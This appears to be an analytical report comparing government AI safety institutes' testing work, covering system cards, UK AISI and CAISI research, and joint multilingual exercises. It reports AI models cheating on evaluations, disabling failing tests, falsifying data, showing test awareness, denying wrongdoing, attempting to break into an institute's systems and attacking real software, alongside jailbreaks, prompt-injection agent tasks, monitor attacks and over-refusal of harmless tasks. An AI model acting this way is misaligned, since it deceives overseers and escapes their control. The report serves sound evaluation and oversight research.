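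METR's most useful contribution since then was its conclusion, reported by Forkast, that none of its capability estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was robust, because of the tactics the model used during the tests. That is a reason for caution about other testers' figures, including the governments'. The main part of the Astra card has neither a METR section nor a CAISI section.

Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI, using a different test, found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research. Both results could easily be true, since a test of 500 runs has about a 43% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 0.17% of runs. Apollo also found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending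 on its settings, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

In biology, the public learns more from SecureBio than from either government. SecureBio found that Astra answered 57.8% of its virology questions correctly, excluding refusals. OpenAI ran questions from the same source and got 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct. SecureBio also reported its strongest results so far on several other tests. One answer about evading safety checks earned full marks, though SecureBio's experts doubted it would work in practice. CAISI and UK AISI may know more about biological weapons, but they publish little of it.

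Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hacking challenges based on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra did not break into any fully hardened target in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's own experts got it to do so. With up to 64 copies of the model working together, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and built working attacks on both, in 41 hours for the browser and within 12 hours for the operating system. OpenAI therefore rated Astra's hacking ability Critical. Irregular, a good outside tester, had missed the most important ability, perhaps because it gave the model less time and computing power. A government team with similar access might well have missed it too.

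UK AISI's advantage over these organisations is breadth. In OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra, it contributed on hacking, safeguards, monitoring and alignment, while each private tester mostly kept to one or two subjects. No single UK AISI result in those cards is clearly beyond what the best private testers could do. CAISI's material is more distinctive, because few private groups can ask national security agencies to write the scenarios, but the cards describe it too briefly for outsiders to judge.

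### What the cards leave out

A government institute may have tested a model even if the system card does not name one, and Google's cards have left this unclear. In April 2025, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google would not tell Fortune magazine whether UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's first card did not mention outside testing, and a revised card twelve days later referred to "third party external testers" without naming them. After Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google still did not name its testers, so readers could not tell whether they included a government institute. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to involving outsiders only "where required or appropriate".

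UK AISI has tested Gemini, although a reader would not learn this from Google's cards. The New York Times lists Gemini among the leading models in which the institute found major safety gaps.

Companies can also report a finding without naming the tester. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that an outside partner, which it did not name, had seen the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic itself rated the incident low severity, which may be fair, but a company is not the best judge of how serious its own model's behavior was.

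Differences between companies' system cards also distort comparisons between testers. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards lack many things found in Anthropic's. A longer card has more room for minor findings, so a tester who works mainly with Anthropic could look more productive than an equally good one who works with OpenAI. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable they are. Such reviews can expose vague reporting, but they cannot detect findings that a company left out.

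Some findings cannot be publicly linked to a particular system. The New York Times watched UK AISI staff get a chatbot to produce dangerous biological instructions, and agreed not to name the system for safety reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot match this serious finding to a system card or check whether the developer fixed the problem.

The only official total has similar limits. The figure, dozens of vulnerabilities, comes from DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, as cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The reporting year ended in March 2026, so the total probably excludes the weaknesses in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. "Dozens" could mean 30 or 90, and could include both trivial faults and ones that disable every protection. DSIT also funds the institute, so it has an interest in reporting a large number.

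Developers choose what to publish. A finding that makes a model look dangerous is bad for sales, but reporting a weakness that a government found and the company then repaired makes the company look careful. The cards therefore probably include too many repaired weaknesses and too few unresolved ones. Secrecy also distorts the record, mostly to CAISI's disadvantage. If two equally skilled institutes each found ten serious weaknesses, and the public learned of eight from one and one from the other, the first would look eight times as productive. Nobody outside knows what share of UK AISI's and CAISI's findings has been published, so the cards can show that both have found things developers missed, but not how far apart they are in skill.

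## Research the institutes published in their own name

An institute that publishes its own research decides what to ask and which results to print, whereas the developer makes both choices in a system card. Publication also lets outsiders check whether a developer had already published the same result, whether the work needed access that only a developer could give, and whether anyone has repeated it. UK AISI has published much more of this research than CAISI.

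### Two years of tests in one report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025 and combined two years of tests on more than 30 models. Until then the institute had shared its results mainly with AI companies and other parts of government, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Staff usually ran each task ten times per model and plotted the best score so far against release dates to show how fast frontier performance was improving.

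In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and two years later they completed half. Biologists with doctorates averaged 38% on the institute's private biology questions, and the best models scored about 60% higher, or roughly 61% correct. The institute also found that non-experts who used a model to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable set as people who had only the internet. For example, if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, slightly over half of the AI group would have.

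Specialists already knew much of this in outline. OpenAI had compared o1 with human scientists a year earlier. UK AISI used METR's method of measuring progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and took its estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models from outside data.

The comparison of safeguards was more original because it covered several companies. UK AISI's staff found universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. For two systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find one for harmful biology requests rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. The increase is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of systems, and the ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public. If someone published the seven-hour attack, other attackers would also need only minutes.

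Some recent models were still vulnerable to simple jailbreaks that anyone can find. UK AISI did not name the models because, it said, it wanted to show trends rather than compare companies. Withholding the names probably also helps keep the companies cooperative, since they agreed to these attacks and sometimes supplied models before release or with different safeguards. But a hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know which models failed.

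Outside researchers cannot repeat the work because the institute named no models and withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks. METR found a similar trend on its own tasks, which gives the result some support.

The best evidence of the institute's own skill is an experiment on elicitation, in which staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave one model for hacking tasks. The model's score rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% as much text as it needed with the ordinary set-up. AISI concedes that most of the other scores are probably too low, because its staff did not always build such a set-up and often could not train the models further.

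UK AISI promised regular editions. By mid-November 2026, less than a year after the first, it had listed no second edition among its posts. It had updated parts of the first, reporting in May that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, a faster rate than before.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

UK AISI needed much less from developers to study political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined which features of a chatbot change people's minds. The authors came from UK AISI, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, and *Science* published the final version in December 2025.

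The 76,977 participants were British adults from a paid survey site. Each rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. They measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

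The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points.

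Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the shift in opinion from 8.3 points to 10.6. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o, and someone with little money could do the same.

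UK AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* found that many of the claims AI models made to persuade people were wrong. The researchers used a model to rate 466,769 claims, after comparing its judgments with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the model was instructed to rely on facts. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. The paper suggests that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones.

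The main limit is the setting, because participants had agreed to take part in a paid survey, and few voters may choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Developers were hardly involved in the study. The researchers used open models, closed models that anyone can pay to use, and OpenAI's commercial training service, and no AI company employees were among the authors. Because they worked independently, the researchers could not fully retrain most of the closed models to persuade, so a developer could probably build a more persuasive model than any they tested. In its main comparison, the study found a clear advantage for conversation over a written message, which earlier, smaller studies had not found.

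UK AISI described these results less carefully two weeks later in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, where it states that persuasiveness rises with size for both open and closed models. The study found no reliable link among models that developers had trained themselves, with an estimate of 0.3 points per tenfold increase in size and a range from −1.2 to 1.9. The *Trends Report* also lists size among the things that make models less accurate, but larger models in the study were more accurate when the later training was the same.

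In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), six of the researchers and two new colleagues then tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans could. They offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

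| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. That supports the earlier explanation that the AI is persuasive because of the quantity of information it provides. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

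This follow-up extends the first study, but the two teams overlap. PsyPost reports similar effects from a companion study, with experiments during elections in Canada and Poland. In those experiments, chatbots that could not use facts and evidence lost more than half their persuasive power. Hause Lin, who led the companion study, also co-authored the *Science* paper, so the study is only a partly independent check. The *Science* team has published its code, so other researchers could run a fully independent one.

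### Two studies of models that cheat

A model can also pass a test by cheating, and both institutes have searched their test records for such cases. Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman wrote up the American work, which NIST published in December 2025. CAISI built a tool that uses language models to read the transcripts of its past tests, and staff then checked each successful case by hand.

Successful cheating was rare on two of the three benchmarks. On Cybench it occurred in 0.3% of all the models' runs, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 found answers online. Five models made 2,490 attempts at the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. In two of them, o3 looked up an existing fix, and in five, o4-mini satisfied the tests without a proper repair, once by disabling the failing check. On CAISI's partly private version of CVE-Bench, the rate of successful cheating was 4.8%. One task there required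 GPT-4o to craft a request that would trap a server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success.

CAISI's *Background* describes earlier findings of cheating by models. METR had seen models alter the code that scored them. Scale AI had found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosts many test answers. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had written versions of common tests that no model could pass honestly, and some leading models cheated on most of them. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported cheating by models during training.

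CAISI's more original findings concerned its own mistakes. It had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading other testers' transcripts. It had also never instructed models not to look up the answers to Cybench. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it now runs coding tests offline, lets models in hacking tests reach only approved sites, and has rewritten its rules.

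Every model that CAISI names as having cheated successfully is American. Left uncorrected, the cheating would have slightly favoured American models in comparisons with DeepSeek's. CAISI published the problem even though its minister wanted that result, which is a good sign of both competence and honesty. The study used CAISI's own records of mostly public tests, so it needed no special help from developers.

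In July 2026 UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat on the institute's hacking tests and whether they admitted it. An automated monitor checked each run for actions that broke the rules or went beyond the task. All five models cheated in some runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

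That rate is far above most of CAISI's because UK AISI counted attempts to cheat, while CAISI counted only cheating that earned a point. CAISI also found that attempts were much more common than successes. In one of its comparisons, all 14 models tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer, and none succeeded.

When UK AISI's staff asked the models afterwards about what they had done, the models called it wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* took this to mean that most would not admit wrongdoing. UK AISI is more cautious and says some models may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, so reading it was not a reliable way to detect it.

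UK AISI did need access from developers for this study. Anthropic had not made Mythos Preview generally available, and reading a model's full reasoning requires special access. UK AISI had that access for GPT-5.6 Sol but not for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, so it had to leave those two out of part of the analysis. It found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, whereas the Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers found that more capable models generally cheated more. Five models from two companies are too few to settle the question. Nobody seems to have repeated UK AISI's study, though cheating also spoiled METR's separate evaluation of Sol.

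In one case in the study, a configuration error made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. UK AISI published this on 21 July and wrote that it had tightened its security. A week later, it discovered that its agents had attacked a real software project.

The two institutes have since worked together on the problem. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with UK AISI and other testers on how to search transcripts with AI, using software that UK AISI developed with Meridian Labs. A search of written reasoning can catch only what a model writes down. For the *Trends Report*, UK AISI searched 2,700 transcripts for signs that models were underperforming on purpose and found none, but could not rule out hidden cases. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill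 and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Research done with developers

UK AISI has done several of its studies with companies. It lists joint work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. The three concluded that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. AISI has also signed research agreements with Microsoft and with ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices.

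The December 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind is the best documented. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote for the company that it would share private models, data and ideas and publish joint reports. They named three subjects: monitoring models' reasoning, the social and emotional effects of AI, and its effects on the economy. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions only monitoring and economic effects, though it calls them initial areas.

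The institute's parent department, DSIT, signed a wider agreement with Google on the same day. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) gives UK AISI priority access to Google's frontier models. It runs for three years but has no legal force, so Google could end the access at any time. DSIT and Google also plan to explore a version of Gemini for government departments, and Google agrees to develop another based on England's school curriculum. DSIT states that taking part will not affect Google's chances of winning contracts. Even so, DSIT runs the institute that tests Google's models and also hopes to use Google's products, and a harsh report on Gemini would embarrass both DSIT and Google.

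Partnership with developers adds knowledge when the subject of study exists only inside a company. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI described its attacks on the monitors that frontier developers run on their own AI systems. Ordinary customers have no access to these monitors. Partnership has not stopped the institute from publishing unwelcome results. In February it published an automated method of breaking the safeguards on the best-defended models, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

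It would be harder to see if the questions had narrowed. Developers want better ways to monitor reasoning as much as governments do, so the subject fits easily into an agreement. A study that a company refused to support would leave no public trace. The cheating study covered no Google model, although Google had promised priority access seven months earlier. UK AISI gave no reason, and there may be an innocent one. By mid-November 2026, none of the posts the institute listed had announced joint results with Google under the agreement.

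UK AISI's next project also depends on the companies' consent. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute invites developers to help work out good practice that could later become formal standards. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", so developers can decline to adopt a practice, however good the research behind it.

### What the turn to security left out

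When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who feared that many harms would go unaddressed and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact warned that government would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet companies. AI Now, an American research institute, criticised the British institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory because AI models have security weaknesses of their own.

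Ten days after the announcement, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, answered that other programmes in his department deal with bias and that the new name reflects "the priorities they have always focussed on", in a statement reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The second claim is only partly right. Rishi Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would study every risk, including "social harms like bias and misinformation". But the Center for Data Innovation, which also disliked the change and would have preferred an institute that promoted the use of AI, agreed with Kyle that extreme risks had always come first.

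The institute's later work addresses part of the criticism. It surveyed nearly 2,500 voters and found that 32% of chatbot users had used one to research the 2024 election. In an experiment, chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as ordinary internet searches did. In another survey, a third of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. In 2026 the institute published studies on chatbots that flatter their users, whether AI systems disclose that they are AI, and workplace productivity. However, none of its posts since the renaming has "bias" or "discrimination" in the title. UK AISI acknowledges that its programme changes with the government's priorities as well as with the technology.

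CAISI has published less research, so its work has less room to narrow. CAISI says recent posts on its research blog cover contests to attack AI models, the review of transcripts and measurement science. The closest American parallel to the British complaint is Khanna's complaint about the censorship scores that disappeared from CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models.

A small team with rare access to unreleased models has a good reason to study what nobody else can, and universities can study bias without that access. But bias is also a subject on which an institute would need developers least. With an ordinary account and a few thousand matched applications, a tester can find out whether a chatbot marks down job applicants with foreign names. By moving towards hacking and weapons, UK AISI concentrated on the subjects for which it most needs developers to switch off their safeguards and show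 it models early.

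## Institutes outside Britain and America, and who runs the joint tests

Most other national institutes have published few tests of their own, so the best evidence of their skill is their joint work. Ten bodies cooperate through an international network: UK AISI, CAISI, the European Union's AI Office, and the institutes of Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Canada and Kenya. In late 2025 the network replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its title with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". It has published three joint exercises.

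### The smaller institutes

Singapore's institute is the most active of them. It runs its tests on Moonshot, an open-source toolkit unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In 2026 it published the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, about a contest to find weaknesses in AI systems. That year it also published the latest Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities that includes advice on managing the risks of AI agents.

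Among the smaller members, Japan's institute ran the most impressive test on its own. Its staff traced GLM-5.3's misleading ExploitBench score to their own settings. Canada's institute has published advice on what evaluators should disclose, but no comparable test. Australia drew on researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, for its contribution to the joint work, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

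Kenya is the network's only African member. Its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of computers set aside for its work. India had no institute in the network, although the joint exercises covered two of its languages, Hindi and Telugu.

Author lists give a rough idea of how many people each institute could spare for one project. Adan and colleagues estimated from the order of the names that the report of the July 2025 exercise had about 14 authors from Australia, 12 from Singapore, 11 from UK AISI, nine from Canada, seven from South Korea, six from France, four each from the EU AI Office and Kenya, and three from Japan. Some probably work for national laboratories rather than for an institute, so the counts can overstate an institute's size.

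The lists also show that the same seven Koreans and the same four Kenyans worked on both exercises in 2025, so these small teams kept people who had learned how to run such a project. UK AISI, which had more staff to choose from, sent a completely different group each time.

The countries outside this group are probably even weaker at testing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that most had reasonable institutions and laws but lagged in technical evaluation. Chinese organisations wrote most of the report, and a government that tests models in secret would score badly under this method. The finding still fits the joint exercises, where a handful of members did most of the technical work.

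### What the exercises tested

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Refusal of harmful requests, hacking | Agents: fraud, leaks of private data, hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, except in the hacking tests |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Unnamed |
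| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |

The three leading institutes used the 2024 exercise to learn how to run a test together rather than to discover anything about the model. According to NIST, they ran an open-weight model from Meta on well-known public benchmarks and met weekly to compare notes. They acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. The American team ran the multilingual test, in which the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

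The February 2025 exercise produced more new knowledge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated 699 English prompts into nine other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore's staff ran both models on every prompt, and a third model judged the answers. Native speakers at the institutes then marked the answers too, and their verdict overrode the model's when the two differed.

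Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but the results were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Native speakers also noticed failures that a pass rate doesn't show. In Kiswahili, Telugu, Cantonese, Malay and Mandarin, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, refusals tended to be indirect because a blunt one would be impolite.

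A small institute can learn this sort of thing without a developer's help. One of the two models officially supports only English, so its developer had made no promises about the other nine languages. The judging model disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, so a company that relied on automatic scoring would have misscored many of them.

The report has weaknesses of its own. Most languages had few markers, and the published results come from a single run. Vij and colleagues name the two models but don't say which got which scores, so users can't tell how safe either one is. They also say both models have 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, but the open-weight versions of Mistral Large have more than 100 billion, so either the name or the size is wrong.

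### Agents in nine languages

The July 2025 exercise moved from chatbots to agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks in each language, covering fraud and leaks of private information. Some tasks openly asked the agent to commit a crime. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained an instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. Others were vague or careless, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

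The members adapted most of the tasks from public benchmarks. Kenyan staff wrote ten new ones on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, about 6% of the total. Translating tasks for agents was much harder than translating questions, because the agents' tools are pieces of code. If a translator changed a customer's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent failed for a reason unrelated to safety.

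The stronger of the two agents passed 46% of the tasks on average and the weaker one 23%, far below the results for chatbots in February. These figures overstate the danger, because an agent also failed a task if it refused a harmless request or, in the vague or careless tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rate is a poor measure of both incompetence and harmful behaviour because it combines them, and Seah and colleagues recommend separate figures for each kind of task.

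Comparisons between languages are even less reliable. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 46%, the standard error is about four points, so a gap of up to roughly eleven points between two languages could be chance. The stronger agent's results ranged from 33% to 57%, which is too wide for chance alone. But different institutes marked different languages, so some of that range may come from differences between markers. The judging models were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter than people in Mandarin, which would happen if the Mandarin markers were unusually lenient.

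The hacking tests instead examined which settings change a model's score. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier challenges. They gave each model ten attempts at every task, then changed one setting at a time. Altering the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Ten attempts gave hardly more certainty than five, so a small institute could halve its computing bill by running five.

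One model used up its token allowance on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Doubling the allowance barely improved its score, which suggests it was repeating itself without making progress. Neither model gained much beyond a million tokens. But GPT-5.5 was still improving at 100 million tokens when UK AISI tested it in 2026, so an institute that kept to the 2025 limit would badly underestimate a current model.

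### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in each exercise. Their PAAI framework separates control over a test's design from control over the resources it needs. Ten members took part in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third, which the United States skipped, making 29 records. The institute led in eight of these, ran models without leading in five, and only translated, marked, wrote tasks or helped with the analysis in nine. The other seven records are blank because the 2024 report names only the three leaders.

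| Institute | Exercises with a known role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it, and the leaders built the tools for analysing the results. In 2025 Singapore wrote the marking guides and the spreadsheets that turned marks into scores, and UK AISI supplied HiBayES, its statistical software. Other members could discuss what counted as harmful, but they applied that definition with the leaders' tools.

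Australia is the clearest exception among the members that never led. In February 2025 its staff reran the Mandarin tests with the same settings on a slightly different computing set-up to see whether that changed the results. Japan did the same for Japanese. In July Australia was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests. It could therefore run a test without supervision, though others had designed both tests.

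In July, France and South Korea each took on the harder task of changing the test's design. Singapore's instructions told the judging model to decide first whether a task was criminal, tampered with or innocent, and then to assess the agent's behaviour. French staff noticed that the testers already knew the answer to the first question. They wrote shorter instructions without it, added a question about whether the agent's tools had failed, and reran the whole test on a model they hosted themselves. Finding a flaw in a method that a more experienced institute had built is better evidence of expertise than marking a spreadsheet.

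Korean staff ran the stronger agent five times at each of eleven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect. They also found that larger models usually did better than smaller ones. In one case on fraud a larger model did worse, and they suspected that the judge had mislabelled some answers.

The EU AI Office ran the hacking tests but had no recorded part in designing them. Kenyan staff, by contrast, helped to design the July tasks, but Singapore ran them. Of the four non-leading members that contributed substantially to the July design (France, South Korea, Australia and Kenya), only Kenya did not also run models.

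### What the documents cannot settle

Canada and Kenya have no recorded model run in any exercise. Adan and colleagues point out that Canada is rich, so money alone can't explain the pattern, and that neither record shows whether the institute chose its role. Canada may have volunteered for Farsi and Cantonese because it had the speakers, and left the computing to Singapore because results are easier to compare when one team runs everything. Reports also tend to describe the leaders' work in more detail, so a missing entry may only mean that nobody recorded the work.

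Japan's institute has no recorded model run in July 2025, but its later work on GLM-5.3 showed that it could run a very large model and diagnose a faulty test. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan among the leaders of the July exercise, while the exercise's own report names only Singapore and Britain. If the Australian paper is right, not every institute that led the exercise has a recorded model run.

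Cost probably didn't keep Canada and Kenya from running models. Gemma 2's 27 billion parameters take up 27 gigabytes at one byte each, about a fifth of the memory on one of the chips CAISI used for GLM-5.2. An institute could rent such a chip by the hour. Testing the strongest open models costs far more, so Kenya's lack of dedicated computers matters more for its future work than it did for these exercises.

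Adan and colleagues class both of Kenya's roles as extractive collaboration, their term for contributing to a project that others control. The label fits February 2025, when Kenyan staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. It seems harsh for July, when they wrote tasks about frauds they wanted to test, helped to analyse the hacking runs and appeared as co-authors. But the criticism holds in substance, because Kenya had no recorded way to decide what counted as a danger in Kenya and then test for it. The judging models were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had the least say over how the models worked.

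### Learning from London and Singapore

The smaller institutes seem to have learned from the shared exercises. Between February and July 2025, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office went from no recorded model runs to running tests, and Kenya went from marking answers to writing tasks. The members also learned from their mistakes by July, when they used two judging models instead of one and Singapore hid the judges' verdicts from the human markers to avoid influencing them. Two exercises are too few to prove that they caused the improvement, since these institutes were young and might have been hiring anyway.

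Dependence on other governments is also less serious than dependence on developers. Anyone can download Moonshot and Inspect, and Singapore published the February datasets, so nobody can take them away from Kenya or Canada. UK AISI and the Singaporeans have no obvious reason to want a particular score, since they are not the ones being tested.

The more serious risk is that the institutes all make the same mistake. The July hacking tests used CAISI's version of Cybench, British software to run it and British statistical methods to interpret the results, though CAISI took no part. A bug in any of these would have misled UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia. The members varied temperature, instructions and tools, but not the underlying software. They would learn more if two institutes each built their own test of the same ability, though this would cost more.

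The exercises also gave nobody practice with the most important kind of access, which is to models that are unreleased or have their safeguards switched off. Nothing in the reports suggests that any of the tested models was either. A Korean or Canadian tester who took part in every exercise would have learned how to run and mark a test, but not how to negotiate with OpenAI or how to use a week of access to an unreleased model. UK AISI has that experience, but the other institutes did not gain it through the exercises.

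When Adan and colleagues checked in October 2026, they found no published joint exercise after July 2025. An institute that built its skills mainly through joint work could have lost them in that time. Japan's test of GLM-5.3 shows that at least one member continued testing on its own.

### The EU AI Office's legal powers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, both tests models and enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since August 2025 the Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to tell the Commission about them and to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026.

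The EU AI Office's powers are now in force. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can request information, get access to a model for evaluation, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluators, whose access can extend to source code. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to provide information or access.

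The Office calls its technical discussions with providers the "first tool of choice" and says it may use its powers when discussions are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

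At least two companies have since faced harder questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, says that the Office wrote to both after their models broke into outside organisations during tests that summer. The Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Office may learn a good deal from the replies, but it will still depend on the companies for that information.

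The EU AI Office does not appear to have evaluated any model under its new powers by early December 2026. The only tests it has run were part of the July 2025 exercise, which UK AISI led and which used open models (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The Office may have evaluated a model privately, since it need not announce an evaluation while it is dealing with a provider.

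Another EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, has gone further with closed models. In September 2026 it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It got Mythos 5 only after five months of talks, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). UK AISI had published its findings on an earlier Mythos six days after Anthropic announced that model. ENISA got access about five weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, which may have encouraged Anthropic, but the talks had begun long before. UK AISI's good relationship with Anthropic and record of useful tests got it access faster than the prospect of enforcement did for ENISA.

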